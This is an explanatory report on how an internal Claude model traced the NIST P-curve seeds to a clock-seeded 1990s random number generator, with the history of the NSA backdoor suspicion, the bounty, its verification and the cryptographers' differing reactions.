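# Reactions to Claude's reconstruction of the NIST elliptic curve seeds

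## The curve seeds, the suspicion and Anthropic's finding

The NIST P-curves are five elliptic curves, a kind of equation that cryptographers use to build digital signatures and other protections. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published them in a federal standard in 2000 as P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521. Many of the certificates that secure the web now use P-256 or P-384. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, supplied a "seed" for each curve, a 160-bit number from which anyone can recompute part of the curve's equation. The agency never explained how it got the seeds, and for about 25 years some people suspected that it had picked them to plant a weakness that only it could use.

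On 16 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an internal version of its Claude model had found the source of the NIST elliptic curve seeds. They came from an ordinary 1990s random number generator, started from a computer's clock. Cryptographers, cryptocurrency firms, security commentators and journalists responded within days and disagreed about how much the discovery mattered.

### Signatures, curves and parameters

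A digital signature lets someone prove that a message came from the holder of a private key without revealing the key. The signer computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) is one method for creating and checking these signatures. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), describes ECDSA as the most widely used standard in elliptic curve cryptography.

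The P-curves all have the same form, which the mathematician John D. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives as

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*)

Here *p* is a large prime number, and "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. The coordinates *x* and *y* are whole numbers below *p*, so the curve is a very large but finite set of points. A fixed rule combines any two points into a third. Everyone who uses the curve shares the same starting point, called the base point *G*. A private key is a secret whole number *k*, and the public key is the point produced by combining *k* copies of *G*. A computer can calculate the public key from *k* in a fraction of a second. Recovering *k* from the public key is called the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem, and no published method solves it in practice for a well-chosen curve the size of P-256.

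The parameters that define a curve are the prime *p*, the coefficient *b* and the base point. Few people have worried about the primes, which the designers picked for convenient arithmetic. P-192 uses 2¹⁹² − 2⁶⁴ − 1, and P-521 is named after its prime, 2⁵²¹ − 1. The suspicion fell on *b*. Cook writes that the curve should be secure for nearly all values of *b*, as far as anyone knows, but that in principle somebody with inside knowledge could engineer a value that makes the hard problem easy. Such a weakness, known only to whoever planted it, is called a backdoor.

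### From a seed to a curve

The procedure that the P-curves' designers followed partly addresses this worry. It comes from ANSI X9.62, a standard that a committee of the American National Standards Institute wrote for the banking industry in the late 1990s.

1. The designer takes a seed, which for the P-curves is 160 bits (20 bytes) long.
2. The designer puts the seed through SHA-1, a hash function. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work out in advance which input would give a desired output. Because SHA-1 produces only 160 bits and the curves need more, the designer also hashes the seed plus one, the seed plus two and so on, and joins the results into one long number *c*.
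3. From *c* the designer computes the coefficient *b*, which has to satisfy *b*²*c* = −27 (mod *p*).
4. The designer counts the points on the resulting curve. For a P-curve that count must be a prime number, and the curve has to pass some further tests. If it fails, the designer throws the seed away and goes back to the first step with another.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda estimated in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* that only one hashed seed in a few hundred leads to a usable curve, because primes are about that rare among numbers of this size. Whoever made the P-curves therefore needed a way to produce seeds in bulk.

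The standard's term for curves made this way is "verifiably at random". Anyone can repeat steps 2 to 4 on the published seed and confirm that *b* follows from it, so the designer cannot have chosen *b* directly. But the procedure does not limit how many seeds the designer may try. As the cryptographer Steve Weis objected on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023), one can keep picking seeds until one of them gives a curve one likes. If a secret flaw affected one usable curve in a million, a designer who knew of it could try a few hundred million seeds and publish one that led to a flawed curve, and that seed would pass every outside check. How much assurance the hash gives therefore depends on the record of how someone chose the seed.

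X9.62 did not require any such record. A seed could be any string, and some authors chose theirs for fun. Weis pointed out that the seeds for several other example curves in the same document contain the name of Minghua Qu, a cryptographer at the Canadian company Certicom, in ordinary text encoding. The seeds from the NSA contained no legible text. The seed for P-256, in hexadecimal, is C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90.

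### Why the silence mattered

Jerry Solinas, a mathematician at the NSA, handed over these seeds. Alfred Menezes, who had chaired the X9.62 committee, confirmed this to Weis in writing but left open whether Solinas had generated the seeds himself. P-192 and P-256 first appeared as examples in the banking standard. NIST adopted them in 2000 in its own signature standard, FIPS 186-2, and added the other three.

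For some years, the missing explanation interested mainly specialists. That changed with the controversy over Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator of the random numbers that cryptographic software needs for its keys. *The Twisted Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator* (Mui, Tang and Walsh, 2025) describes how the NSA developed the generator and NIST standardised it in 2006. The design contains two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Whoever chose those points could have kept a secret number linking them. With that number, they could predict the generator's future output from a short stretch of its past output, and so break the encryption that relied on it.

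Weis recalled on the podcast that outside cryptographers noticed the possibility almost as soon as the standard appeared. It later emerged that the NSA had paid companies to support the generator in their products. The documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion. Mui and colleagues still call the generator "potentially backdoored", while the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*, says outright that the NSA backdoored it.

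Schneier added in the same note that the constants of Dual_EC_DRBG are a separate matter from the curve seeds. In Dual_EC_DRBG everyone could see what form a backdoor would take, and the only doubt was whether someone held the secret number. By contrast, nobody has ever publicly identified a class of weak curves that the P-curve seeds could have been chosen to produce. Valsorda said that the fixed points in Dual_EC_DRBG work like a public key with a private half, whereas a curve seed is only an input to a hash. The Dual_EC_DRBG affair therefore supplied no evidence against the curves, but it removed the main reason for giving the NSA the benefit of the doubt, since the same agency had passed unexplained constants to the same standards body a few years earlier.

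### The joke sentence

After the Snowden leaks, people began to ask Solinas directly. Daniel Bernstein, who designed the rival curve Curve25519, emailed him on 6 September 2014, according to Cook. Solinas replied that the seeds were hashes of a humorous English message, but that he no longer remembered the wording or the exact method. In the version Anthropic quotes, the message was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" or "Bob and Jerry rule", probably with a counter attached. Bob was Bob Reiter, who had written the code and did not remember the details either. A search for archives had turned up nothing.

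The story spread by word of mouth. In one retelling, which Valsorda quotes, the NSA replaced or upgraded Solinas's computer after the work and the phrase was lost; when the controversy began, Solinas tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none matched.

Weis (2019), in *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, asked NIST under the Freedom of Information Act for any document on how the curves were chosen. NIST answered in September 2019 that it had none. Weis asked whether NIST really had no documentation of its own recommendations, and an appeal followed. His request had said the curves first appeared in the 2013 edition of the standard, but they date from the 2000 edition, and he later conceded on the podcast that someone more experienced might have worded it better. The NSA replied once to a parallel request and then stopped responding.

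In 2023 Weis returned to the matter and published an article on what he had gathered. By then he had heard the joke-sentence story from four people, two of them former NSA employees. One source did not want to be quoted for fear of embarrassing Solinas, who had died early that year and could not be asked again. The story rested on recollection, most of it second-hand, and on the circumstantial fact that the seeds are 160 bits long, the same length as a SHA-1 output. Weis found the length telling but did not treat the matter as settled. He said on Security Cryptography Whatever that it could "just be him rolling dice on his table too".

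After reading the article, Valsorda announced a bounty on 5 October 2023 for the "pre-seeds", the inputs used to produce the seeds of the five P-curves. He and eleven other contributors put up $12,288, which would triple to $36,864 if the winner gave it to a US charity. Half would go to the first person to explain at least one seed and half to the first to explain all five. Any method would count, including brute force, clever guessing, tracking down retired NSA employees and finding an old backup.

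Valsorda addressed the call mainly to people who crack passwords, since they are used to guessing forgotten text from its hash. SHA-1 is fast to compute, so a searcher could test vast numbers of sentences, with and without full stops, counters and line breaks. Schneier relayed the view that a match would be "a pretty devastating blow" to the theory of malicious curves. Valsorda was slightly more cautious. He wrote that even an English sentence would not be a complete guarantee, because a determined sceptic could reply that the NSA had hashed many sentences and kept a convenient one. He also warned that the recollections might be wrong in their details. Nobody claimed the money for three years.

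### What Anthropic announced

People at Anthropic had also searched for the sentence and found nothing. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the passphrase theory. The model had the answer in under 30 minutes. Leaving out the theory may have made the difference, since it had led every earlier searcher to guess sentences, but showing this would take a comparison with prompts that included it. Weis, who had done more than anyone to document the story of the joke sentence, had meanwhile joined Anthropic and was one of the ten people whose claim on the bounty overturned that story.

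According to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), an explainer based on Anthropic's post, the work started from a guess that a program written in the 1990s would probably have used a random number generator from the C standard library. Claude tested the published seeds for traces of such a generator, found them, and used a standard mathematical method to recover the generator's starting values.

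The generator belongs to the rand48 family of pseudorandom number generators, programs that turn a starting value into a long sequence of numbers that look random. It stores a single 48-bit number, the state. At each step it multiplies the state by one constant, adds another, keeps the remainder after division by 2⁴⁸ and outputs the leading part of the result. The same starting value always produces the same sequence, so programmers who want a different sequence each time often start the generator from the Unix time, the number of seconds since the beginning of 1970. Whoever wrote the curve program did this too. Anthropic names the function as lrand48 and Valsorda names it as drand48. The two accounts are compatible, since both functions do the same arithmetic on the same state and differ only in that lrand48 returns a whole number and drand48 returns a fraction between 0 and 1.

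Generators of this type are unsuitable for making secret keys because an observer can predict their output. Predictability is not a defect here, because a curve seed is published with the standard and the security of the curve does not depend on the seed being hard to guess.

*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) lists the clock reading for P-256 as 871,696,354 seconds, which is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, or shortly before 10 p.m. on 15 August at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland. The program started the generator from that number and drew one byte at a time, with each successive 20 bytes forming a candidate seed. For each candidate, the X9.62 procedure hashed the seed, derived *b*, counted the curve's points and tested the result. The 1,842nd candidate, made from bytes 36,821 to 36,840, was C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90, the seed that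 NIST printed three years later.

The other four P-curves have the same kind of origin, as Valsorda's list shows.

| Curve | Clock reading at the start (UTC) | Position of the published seed |
|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th |

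Five other example curves in the banking standard, which never became NIST curves, also fit the pattern. Two of them came from the same run as P-192, because the program continued after its first success. The dates agree with what people already believed, that Solinas produced the seeds in or around 1997. His memory of a counter was also close, since the program stepped through candidates in order until one worked. The reconstruction doesn't include the joke sentence. It does include hashing, but this comes after the seed, as part of the public procedure. It is conceivable that this is the hashing Solinas half remembered seventeen years later.

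Anthropic's post goes beyond what the bounty required. NIST's standard also contains curves over binary fields, which use a different kind of arithmetic and are rarely deployed. Owen reports that four of their seeds trace back to the same generator, but the starting values correspond to dates in February 1984. Doubling those values gives 17 April 1998, two weeks after the run that produced P-224, and Anthropic suggests that the program may have halved the clock reading. The team also traced the base points of six curves from May 1997, including P-192, to the random number generator in FreeLIP, a library by the mathematician Arjen Lenstra for arithmetic with very large numbers. According to Anthropic, nobody had explained a NIST base point before. Some questions remain, including why the program passed over several seeds that would have worked.

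Anthropic's post includes the clock readings, the positions and a short Python program that regenerates the seeds, so readers can check the result themselves. Valsorda confirmed it with his own code. Anthropic wrote that it had found no attack on ECDSA and no weakness in the curves, that the result makes a deliberate backdoor much less plausible, and that users need not change anything. It noted that most researchers already trusted the curves and invited readers to take the news as "a fun closing chapter".

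## The case that the finding clears the curves

Filippo Valsorda published the fullest case for the curves on 16 October 2026, two hours after Anthropic's announcement. He argued that the discovery ends a doubt that had done real damage, and said he would now recommend the NIST curves over Curve25519, their main rival.

Valsorda wrote that practitioners had no serious concerns even before the discovery, and that the suspicion appealed mostly to non-specialists. He had dismissed it himself when he launched the bounty in 2023. The Dual_EC_DRBG affair, which made others distrust the seeds, reassured him. Outsiders had noticed the flaw in that generator so quickly that the agency looked to him "kinda bad at backdoors, not magical".

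### Checking the answer and paying the bounty

The Anthropic team emailed its claim to Valsorda on 15 October, the day before the announcement. The bounty was for the text that someone hashed to make the seeds. No such text turned out to exist, but Valsorda paid the full amount anyway.

To check the claim, Valsorda rewrote the generation procedure in Go. His program lists every candidate in the NSA's runs that leads to a usable curve, and the published seeds all appear in the list. But to get this match, he needed two rules that are not in the X9.62 standard.

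One rule in the NSA's program rejected any curve whose number of points took more bits to write down than the prime *p*. The number of points is always close to *p* but can be slightly larger, and the NSA presumably wanted both numbers to fit in the same amount of storage.

Valsorda could not explain the other rule. Even after those rejections, the six runs he lists contain 21 acceptable seeds, and only ten of them became published curves. The P-256 run passed over one usable seed, the 876th candidate, before it reached the published one. The P-224 run passed over three, and the runs for P-384 and P-521 passed over none. Valsorda considered whether the program had skipped candidates because it also used the generator while testing them, but the gaps are irregular. He also suggested a bug that gave the wrong answer about half the time, which would not be surprising, since counting the points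 on curves of this size was state-of-the-art work in 1997. By his estimate, the omissions leave the NSA barely 30 bits of choice, which he considered too few to plant a weakness.

They don't cast doubt on the match itself. Two years contain about 63 million possible clock readings, and the longest run needed 7,026 candidates, so the method could have produced fewer than 2³⁹ different strings in that time. Since there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, the odds of hitting a particular published seed by accident are about one in 2¹²¹. The seeds have been in print since 2000 or earlier, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit.

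Some of the people involved had more than one role. Steve Weis, whose investigation as an outsider inspired the bounty, was on the winning team. Amir Omidi was both one of the ten solvers and one of the prize's funders, but he did not profit from the prize because the team gave the money to charity. Neither man's role affects the answer, since anyone can run the procedure and compare the output with the federal standard.

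Their involvement matters more to the account of how Claude found the answer. Outsiders cannot repeat a private session with an unreleased model, so they have to rely on Anthropic's word for what the prompt contained and how long the work took.

### Suspicion as a harm in itself

Valsorda wrote that "all this speculation harmed confidence in robust cryptographic systems," and gave this as part of his reason for offering the bounty. Distrust had reached beyond the fringe. Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known writers on security, said in 2013 that he no longer trusted the constants and believed the NSA had manipulated them.

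Cook goes further and says that suspicion held back adoption of the curves, but the evidence for this is mixed. int08h's *P-256, Workhorse Elliptic Curve, Dies at 29* (2026), a mock obituary containing much real history, notes that TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure web connections, required every implementation to support P-256. Security keys and passkeys also use the curve. Suspicion therefore did little to limit the use of P-256 where a standard required it. Developers who were free to choose often chose alternatives, and the remote-login program OpenSSH made Ed25519, the signature scheme built on Curve25519, its default in 2023. But Ed25519 was also simpler to implement safely, and neither Cook nor Valsorda tries to measure how much of the shift came from distrust.

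The doubt was especially awkward for organisations that could not switch to other curves. One of these is Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. The rules for publicly trusted certificates allow the NIST curves and the older RSA system but not Ed25519, so a certificate authority that wants elliptic curve signatures has to use the NIST curves. The Anthropic team donated its prize to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit organisation that runs Let's Encrypt, and donating it tripled the sum to $36,864.

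Robinson (2026) wrote in ISRG's response, *A Good Day for Cryptography*, that doubt of this kind "chips away at trust" and that the answer strengthens confidence in cryptography that secures much of the web. She presented the bounty as a public service by engineers who spent their own money to end the speculation. ISRG received the money, and the post is a thank-you that ends with an appeal for donations. It explains why an operator of internet infrastructure welcomed the news but offers no technical assessment.

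Cook went furthest, writing that Anthropic had shown that the curves were not seeded with a backdoor, that Solinas had found the seeds in good faith, and that his memory had simply faded. Anthropic claimed only that a deliberate backdoor had become much less plausible. The reconstruction establishes what the program did, and Solinas's good faith is an inference from that. The inference is natural, because one would expect a programmer who did not care which seed came out to write a program that takes its starting point from the clock.

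Cook also argued that the result does not imply that language models threaten encryption, because the search for the seeds was largely brute force and the cleverness lay in thinking of possibilities to try. Looking for weaknesses in the cryptography itself is a different task.

Several prominent cryptographers and security engineers had helped to fund the bounty, including Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University, Colm MacCárthaigh of Amazon Web Services, David Adrian and the pseudonymous blogger Soatok. Their contributions show that they wanted the question settled, but not what they thought of the answer. Earlier in the year, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in July, Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, since standards bodies were still weighing many new designs. He wrote that unless AI undermined all the hard problems that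 cryptographers rely on, the best outcome would be real confidence in the ones that survived. The seed result fits that hope in a small way, since an AI model examined an old standard and left it looking better.

### The "rehabilitation arc"

Valsorda described the discovery as the completion of a "rehabilitation arc" for NIST elliptic curve cryptography. Critics had many complaints besides the seeds. In 2013, Daniel Bernstein, the designer of Curve25519, and Tanja Lange published SafeCurves, a comparison in which P-256 failed four criteria. A year later, in *How to design an elliptic-curve signature system* on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein wrote that ECDSA was reasonable "if you don't care about simplicity, speed, and security". Valsorda lists three engineering advances that addressed such complaints, and then the seed discovery.

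**Deterministic and hedged signing.** For every ECDSA signature the signer needs a fresh secret number, called a nonce. Lecture slides from UC San Diego set out the calculation. With *k* for the private key, as before, *t* for the nonce, *h* for the hash of the message and *n* for the number of points on the curve, the signature consists of two numbers:

*r* = the *x*-coordinate of *t* copies of *G*

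*s* = *t*⁻¹(*h* + *kr*) (mod *n*)

Everyone can see *r*, *s* and *h*, so each signature gives the public one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *t*. If the signer uses the same nonce for two messages, anyone can solve the two resulting equations for the private key. In 1992 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest warned that the older system from which ECDSA derives gave the poor user enough rope to hang himself. The slides *standardization for the black hat* pair his warning with a case from 2010, when hackers showed that they could forge Sony's signatures for the PlayStation 3 because Sony had used the same nonce every time. int08h points out that P-256 played no part in this, since the danger comes from ECDSA and is the same on any curve.

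Deterministic signing, which an internet standard specified in 2013, removes the need for a random number at this step. The software computes the nonce from the private key and the message, so different messages get different nonces even on a device with a broken random number generator. But signing the same message twice repeats the same calculation, and an attacker who can physically disturb the device during one of the two runs may learn the key by comparing the results. Hedged signing mixes fresh randomness into the computation so that no two runs are alike. If the randomness fails, it is still as safe as the deterministic method.

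**Formally verified arithmetic.** A good nonce does not help if the software leaks it. The cr.yp.to blog discussed a 2014 paper in which researchers recovered secret keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, by timing its ECDSA calculations. Errors in the arithmetic can be just as dangerous. A typical processor handles 64 bits at a time, so software must split a 256-bit number into pieces and carry digits from one piece to the next. The special primes behind the NIST curves allow shortcuts that make the arithmetic fast but intricate. A mistake in one carry may affect so few inputs that random testing never finds it, but an attacker who knows about it can construct such an input and learn something about the key from the wrong result.

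Valsorda points to fiat-crypto, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that generates the arithmetic code and a machine-checked proof that the code is correct for every input. The generated code also performs the same sequence of operations whatever the secret numbers are, which removes one source of timing leaks. The proof covers only this lowest layer of the software, so the rest of a signing program has to be checked in other ways.

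**Complete addition formulas.** The textbook rule for adding two points on a curve uses the slope of the straight line through them, (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁). If the two points are the same, the slope becomes zero divided by zero, and the software has to use a different rule. If one point is the mirror image of the other, the result is a special point that has no ordinary coordinates. Programmers who overlooked one of these cases got wrong answers, sometimes on inputs that an attacker could supply. Those who handled each case separately risked making the running time depend on the private key. Valsorda called this the curves' "major footgun", meaning a feature that makes it easy for programmers to introduce bugs.

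In 2015 Joost Renes, Craig Costello and Lejla Batina published practical formulas that work for every pair of points on a curve like P-256. Software that uses them follows the same steps each time and has no exceptional cases to detect. Ed25519 already had formulas of this kind, and P-256's lack of them was one of the four reasons it had failed the SafeCurves assessment.

**Known seeds.** Another of the four counts was that P-256 was not "rigid", meaning that its designers had not shown that stated rules left them almost no choice. The discovery largely answers that objection, which better engineering could never have done. Knowing the clock readings doesn't change the curve or fix any software, though, and by Valsorda's standards this is probably the least important of the four improvements. He wrote in 2023 that rigidity was overrated, because there is no objectively best choice and a clever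 designer can find a rational argument for many different ones.

### Preferring the NIST curves to Curve25519

These improvements mostly bring the NIST curves level with Curve25519. Valsorda seems to prefer the NIST curves because they have prime order. In 2023 he wrote that cryptographers had "painfully learned to appreciate the value of prime order curves".

The number of points on each P-curve is prime. On Curve25519 it is eight times a prime, and the factor of eight, called the cofactor, gives the curve a few points that cycle back to the start after at most eight steps. Designers of ordinary key exchange know how to handle these points. In more elaborate protocols, an attacker can sometimes add one of these points to a legitimate value and get a second value that passes the same checks, which is a serious problem if the protocol relies on each value being unique. The P-curves have no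 such points, so their users do not have to defend against this attack.

Valsorda called the recommendation personal and joked that the curves had been rehabilitated just in time for post-quantum signatures to replace them. The recommendation lasted less than seven weeks as practical advice. On 2 December, the NSA urged a rapid move to post-quantum algorithms after AI companies had privately reported new cryptographic discoveries to the government. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the advisory's wording that both P-256 and Curve25519 were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

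Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was not convinced. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA, so he would have expected the advisory to name them even without a new attack. He thought the advisory's public wording could not show whether he or Valsorda was right. However, in a note reproduced in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He added that he did not know the details and that cryptographers use "broken" in a different sense from other people.

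None of these reports mentions the seeds. If Valsorda is right that Curve25519 is affected too, the unexplained numbers in P-256 are unlikely to be the cause, because Curve25519 has none. His October argument about where the seeds came from still holds, but he no longer recommends P-256 for new systems.

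## The case that the finding changes little

Anthropic said it had investigated the seeds to settle old concerns about ECDSA, and it advised users to do nothing differently. That advice was right for existing users, because the discovery changed none of the published numbers. It fits less well for people choosing a curve for a new system, since Valsorda gave the explanation of the seeds as one of his reasons for preferring the NIST curves.

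The advice was soon outdated, though for a reason with no known connection to the seeds. After the NSA's advisory of 2 December, Valsorda wrote that he was discussing how to drop key exchange on 256-bit curves wherever he had the authority.

Some people think the seed discovery changes little because they never doubted the curves, so they learned nothing new from an innocent explanation. Others object that the curves should never have needed explaining, and that an answer 26 years late does not fix the process that produced them.

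### Whether outsiders would have noticed a weakness

Koblitz and Menezes give the best-known defence of the curves in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015), and Valsorda still called that defence convincing in October. Neal Koblitz is one of the two mathematicians who proposed elliptic curve cryptography in 1985, and Alfred Menezes co-wrote the *Guide to Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2004), so both had some stake in the field's reputation. They say that their essay is not an academic paper and that some of its facts come from people who wished to remain anonymous.

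They set out to answer a specific suspicion: that the NSA knew in 1997 of a class of weak curves and tried seeds until one of them produced a member of that class. Their reply begins with the size such a class would need. For a fixed 256-bit prime there are about 2²⁵⁷ essentially different curves, and roughly one in 2⁸ has a prime number of points. Suppose the NSA could break one in 2⁴⁰ of those, or about one in a trillion. It would have had to try about 2⁴⁸ seeds to find one, and the number of breakable curves would be

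2²⁵⁷ × 2⁻⁸ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2²⁰⁹

Koblitz and Menezes think it highly unlikely that outside researchers would have overlooked so large a family from 1997 to 2015.

The arithmetic is sound, and its assumptions favored those who suspect the NSA. It allowed for a search through 2⁴⁸ seeds, or about 280 trillion candidates, when counting the points on even one random curve was hard. The P-256 run stopped at its 1,842nd candidate. If the NSA had only the 30 bits of choice that Valsorda allows, about one usable curve in 2³⁰ would have to be weak for the plan to work, and the weak class would grow from 2²⁰⁹ curves to about 2²¹⁹. The October discovery therefore strengthens the argument by making the required class about a thousand times larger, but this adds little for anyone who already found a hidden class of 2²⁰⁹ curves incredible.

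The calculation assumes that the NSA would have tried one seed after another. Koblitz and Menezes accepted that they had overstated the technical difficulty, after Bernstein and Lange described a cleverer search that needs a much smaller class of weak curves.

It is harder to judge whether outsiders would have found the class. Even a large class can be hard to find, since a researcher testing random curves would meet a weak one only once in a trillion attempts. Mathematicians have instead found weak curves through theory, and their record supports Koblitz and Menezes. Researchers identified one weak class, the supersingular curves, in 1990. In 1997 the public learned of another, the anomalous curves, whose number of points equals the prime *p*. For a 256-bit prime, the number of points can take about 2¹³⁰ values, only one of which makes a curve anomalous. Anomalous curves are therefore far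 rarer than the class the NSA would have needed, yet three sets of researchers discovered their weakness independently. In 2018 Koblitz and Menezes wrote that nobody had yet found another weak class over prime fields.

That attack on anomalous curves is also part of why the NIST curves have seeds. Members of the standards committees worried that mathematicians might find more special classes, and the X9.62 committee decided to include random curves because they were unlikely to belong to any such class. An NSA representative offered to supply suitable curves, since few others could count the points. Checking a claimed count is quick, so the committee did not have to trust the agency on that.

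The NSA has probably been ahead of outsiders before. It proposed the first version of the hash function SHA in 1993 and made a slight change two years later without saying why. About a decade after that, researchers found a fast way to produce collisions (two inputs with the same hash) in the original that did not work on the changed version. Koblitz and Menezes think the agency had likely known of the attack all along. This makes a ten-year lead believable, but for the suspicion about the seeds to be right, the NSA would now need to have had a lead of nearly thirty years.

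The news of December 2026 further challenges their reasoning. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) relays unconfirmed speculation that a new method breaks an *N*-bit curve in about 2^(*N*/3) steps, where the best published general method needs about 2^(*N*/2). An attack on a 256-bit curve would then take about 2⁸⁵ steps, so the curve would offer about 85 bits of security instead of the 128 its users counted on. Cook guesses that breaking one key would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion.

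Koblitz and Menezes considered the same possibility in 2015, just after the NSA removed P-256 from its recommended list and kept P-384. One would expect that choice if the NSA knew of such a method, because P-384 would still have 128 bits of security, a third of 384. Koblitz and Menezes called this conceivable, but they also suggested a more mundane reason, which was that existing methods might improve enough to break P-256 within a few decades.

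Wang (2026) argues in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the NSA has known of an attack since 2015 and that AI companies have now found the same one. He adds that Menezes suspects this too, and links to a LinkedIn post. His circumstantial case relies on the change to the list in 2015, the NSA's advice that year not to spend much on moving to elliptic curves, and its later resistance to combining elliptic curves with post-quantum algorithms.

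Nobody has published the attack, and there are other ways to read the NSA's lists. Garrett notes in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so an algorithm's absence does not in itself show that it is insecure. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University does infer that some curves are no longer strong enough (*The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, SMBlog, 2026). He is not surprised that others are still acceptable, since cryptographers have long known that key length matters.

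If Wang is right, outside cryptographers missed something important that the NSA knew, and their failure to find a weak class of curves is weaker evidence than Koblitz and Menezes supposed. But this would not support the old theory about the seeds, since anyone with a method that works on every 256-bit curve would not need a special seed.

### The NSA's interests and its history

Koblitz and Menezes also argue that planting such a weakness would have gone against the agency's own interests. Anyone clever enough, including Russian and Chinese codebreakers, can discover a mathematical weakness, and the NSA wanted the US government to use these curves. Its representative told a standards meeting in December 1995 that elliptic curve cryptography was secure enough for all US government agencies, including the Federal Reserve. In 2005 the agency approved P-256 and P-384 for protecting classified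 information. Dual_EC_DRBG did not carry the same risk, because only someone who held the secret number could exploit it.

This is a good reason to doubt that the NSA would knowingly have chosen bad curves for its own side, but not a reason to expect it to be candid with everyone else. On Wang's theory, the agency moved government users to P-384 in 2015 and said nothing while the public went on using 256-bit curves for another decade. That would have been consistent with protecting the government, but would have left most users exposed.

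The Information Assurance Directorate, the defensive side of the NSA, produced the curves under Brian Snow and Mike Jacobs. Koblitz and Menezes know of no evidence that either man weakened a standard. They say that power within the agency shifted towards the eavesdropping side after the attacks of September 2001, that both men left their posts in 2002, and that nearly all the misconduct Snowden revealed came later. They call it "ahistorical" to project that misconduct back into the 1990s.

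This is the weakest part of their case because it depends on the reputations of two officials and on what insiders told the writers. The October discovery helps most here because it supplies direct evidence of what the program did in 1997 and 1998, which is stronger than testimony about the officials' character.

Matthew Green, who later helped fund the bounty, drew a more drastic lesson from the essay in a 2015 blog post. He wrote that a weak class of 2²⁰⁹ curves would call into question the decision to use elliptic curves at all, so replacing the NIST curves would not be enough. Garret (2015) quoted the post in *Abandoning ECC*, a message to a mailing list.

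That is a fair point about confidence, because a hidden family of that size would mean that experts understood the subject much less well than they thought. But it goes too far as practical advice. If one curve in a trillion is weak, a curve picked honestly at random is almost certainly strong, and the danger comes only from someone picking a curve dishonestly. Even people who believe in a hidden weak class could therefore keep using elliptic curves, provided they chose them by a method nobody could manipulate.

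### The demand for rigid curves

Critics asked from the beginning for a verifiable way to choose the curves. One of them, writing for the security company MIRACL before anyone had explained the seeds, recalled that few people had taken his concerns seriously when the curves appeared. He had known and liked Solinas, and he thought naivety more likely than malice. This did not restore his trust, because "once trust is tarnished, there is really no way back." He favoured curves whose designers could show that they had not picked them from a small weak set, and he had suggested at the time deriving them from the digits of a fixed number.

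Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange made this wish a formal requirement in SafeCurves, as a rigidity test that P-256 failed. Curve25519 is an example of what they wanted. Bernstein fixed the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19, published his conditions for speed and security, and took the smallest coefficient that met them, 486,662. Readers may dislike the conditions, but they can see them all and repeat the search. With the NIST curves, they could repeat only the steps after the choice of seed.

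A stated procedure can still hide many choices. In 2015, Bernstein, Chou, Lange and colleagues made this point in *How to manipulate curve standards*, a satirical paper known as BADA55. The paper pretends to advise "Jerry", an official who writes curve standards and secretly wants to break them. Jerry knows a weakness that affects a small fraction of the curves that everyone else considers secure. To exploit it, he needs enough acceptable-looking ways to generate a curve for one of them to produce a weak one.

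With hashed seeds like those of the NIST curves, Jerry can keep trying seeds. The more surprising result concerns "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", familiar constants that designers use to show they have nothing to hide. The public had accepted sines in the hash function MD5, square roots in SHA-1, cube roots in SHA-2 and the golden ratio in the cipher RC5. Bernstein and colleagues therefore predicted that the public would also accept the cosine of 1, and used it for one of their own curves. They limited themselves to 17 such constants and their reciprocals.

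A designer also makes many small technical decisions, each with several defensible answers, and the possibilities multiply. The team considered Brainpool, a set of curves published in 2005 whose designers used familiar constants as seeds. Plausible variations on that procedure yield millions of curves, enough for Jerry to target a one-in-a-million weakness. Microsoft's researchers had proposed taking the smallest acceptable coefficient instead, and variations on their rules yield hundreds of thousands of curves. To show that it could hit a rare target, the team made curves whose coefficients contain the hexadecimal digits BADA55, a harmless pattern that has nothing to do with security. In a follow-up, the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson posted a program that generates close to two million innocent-looking constants.

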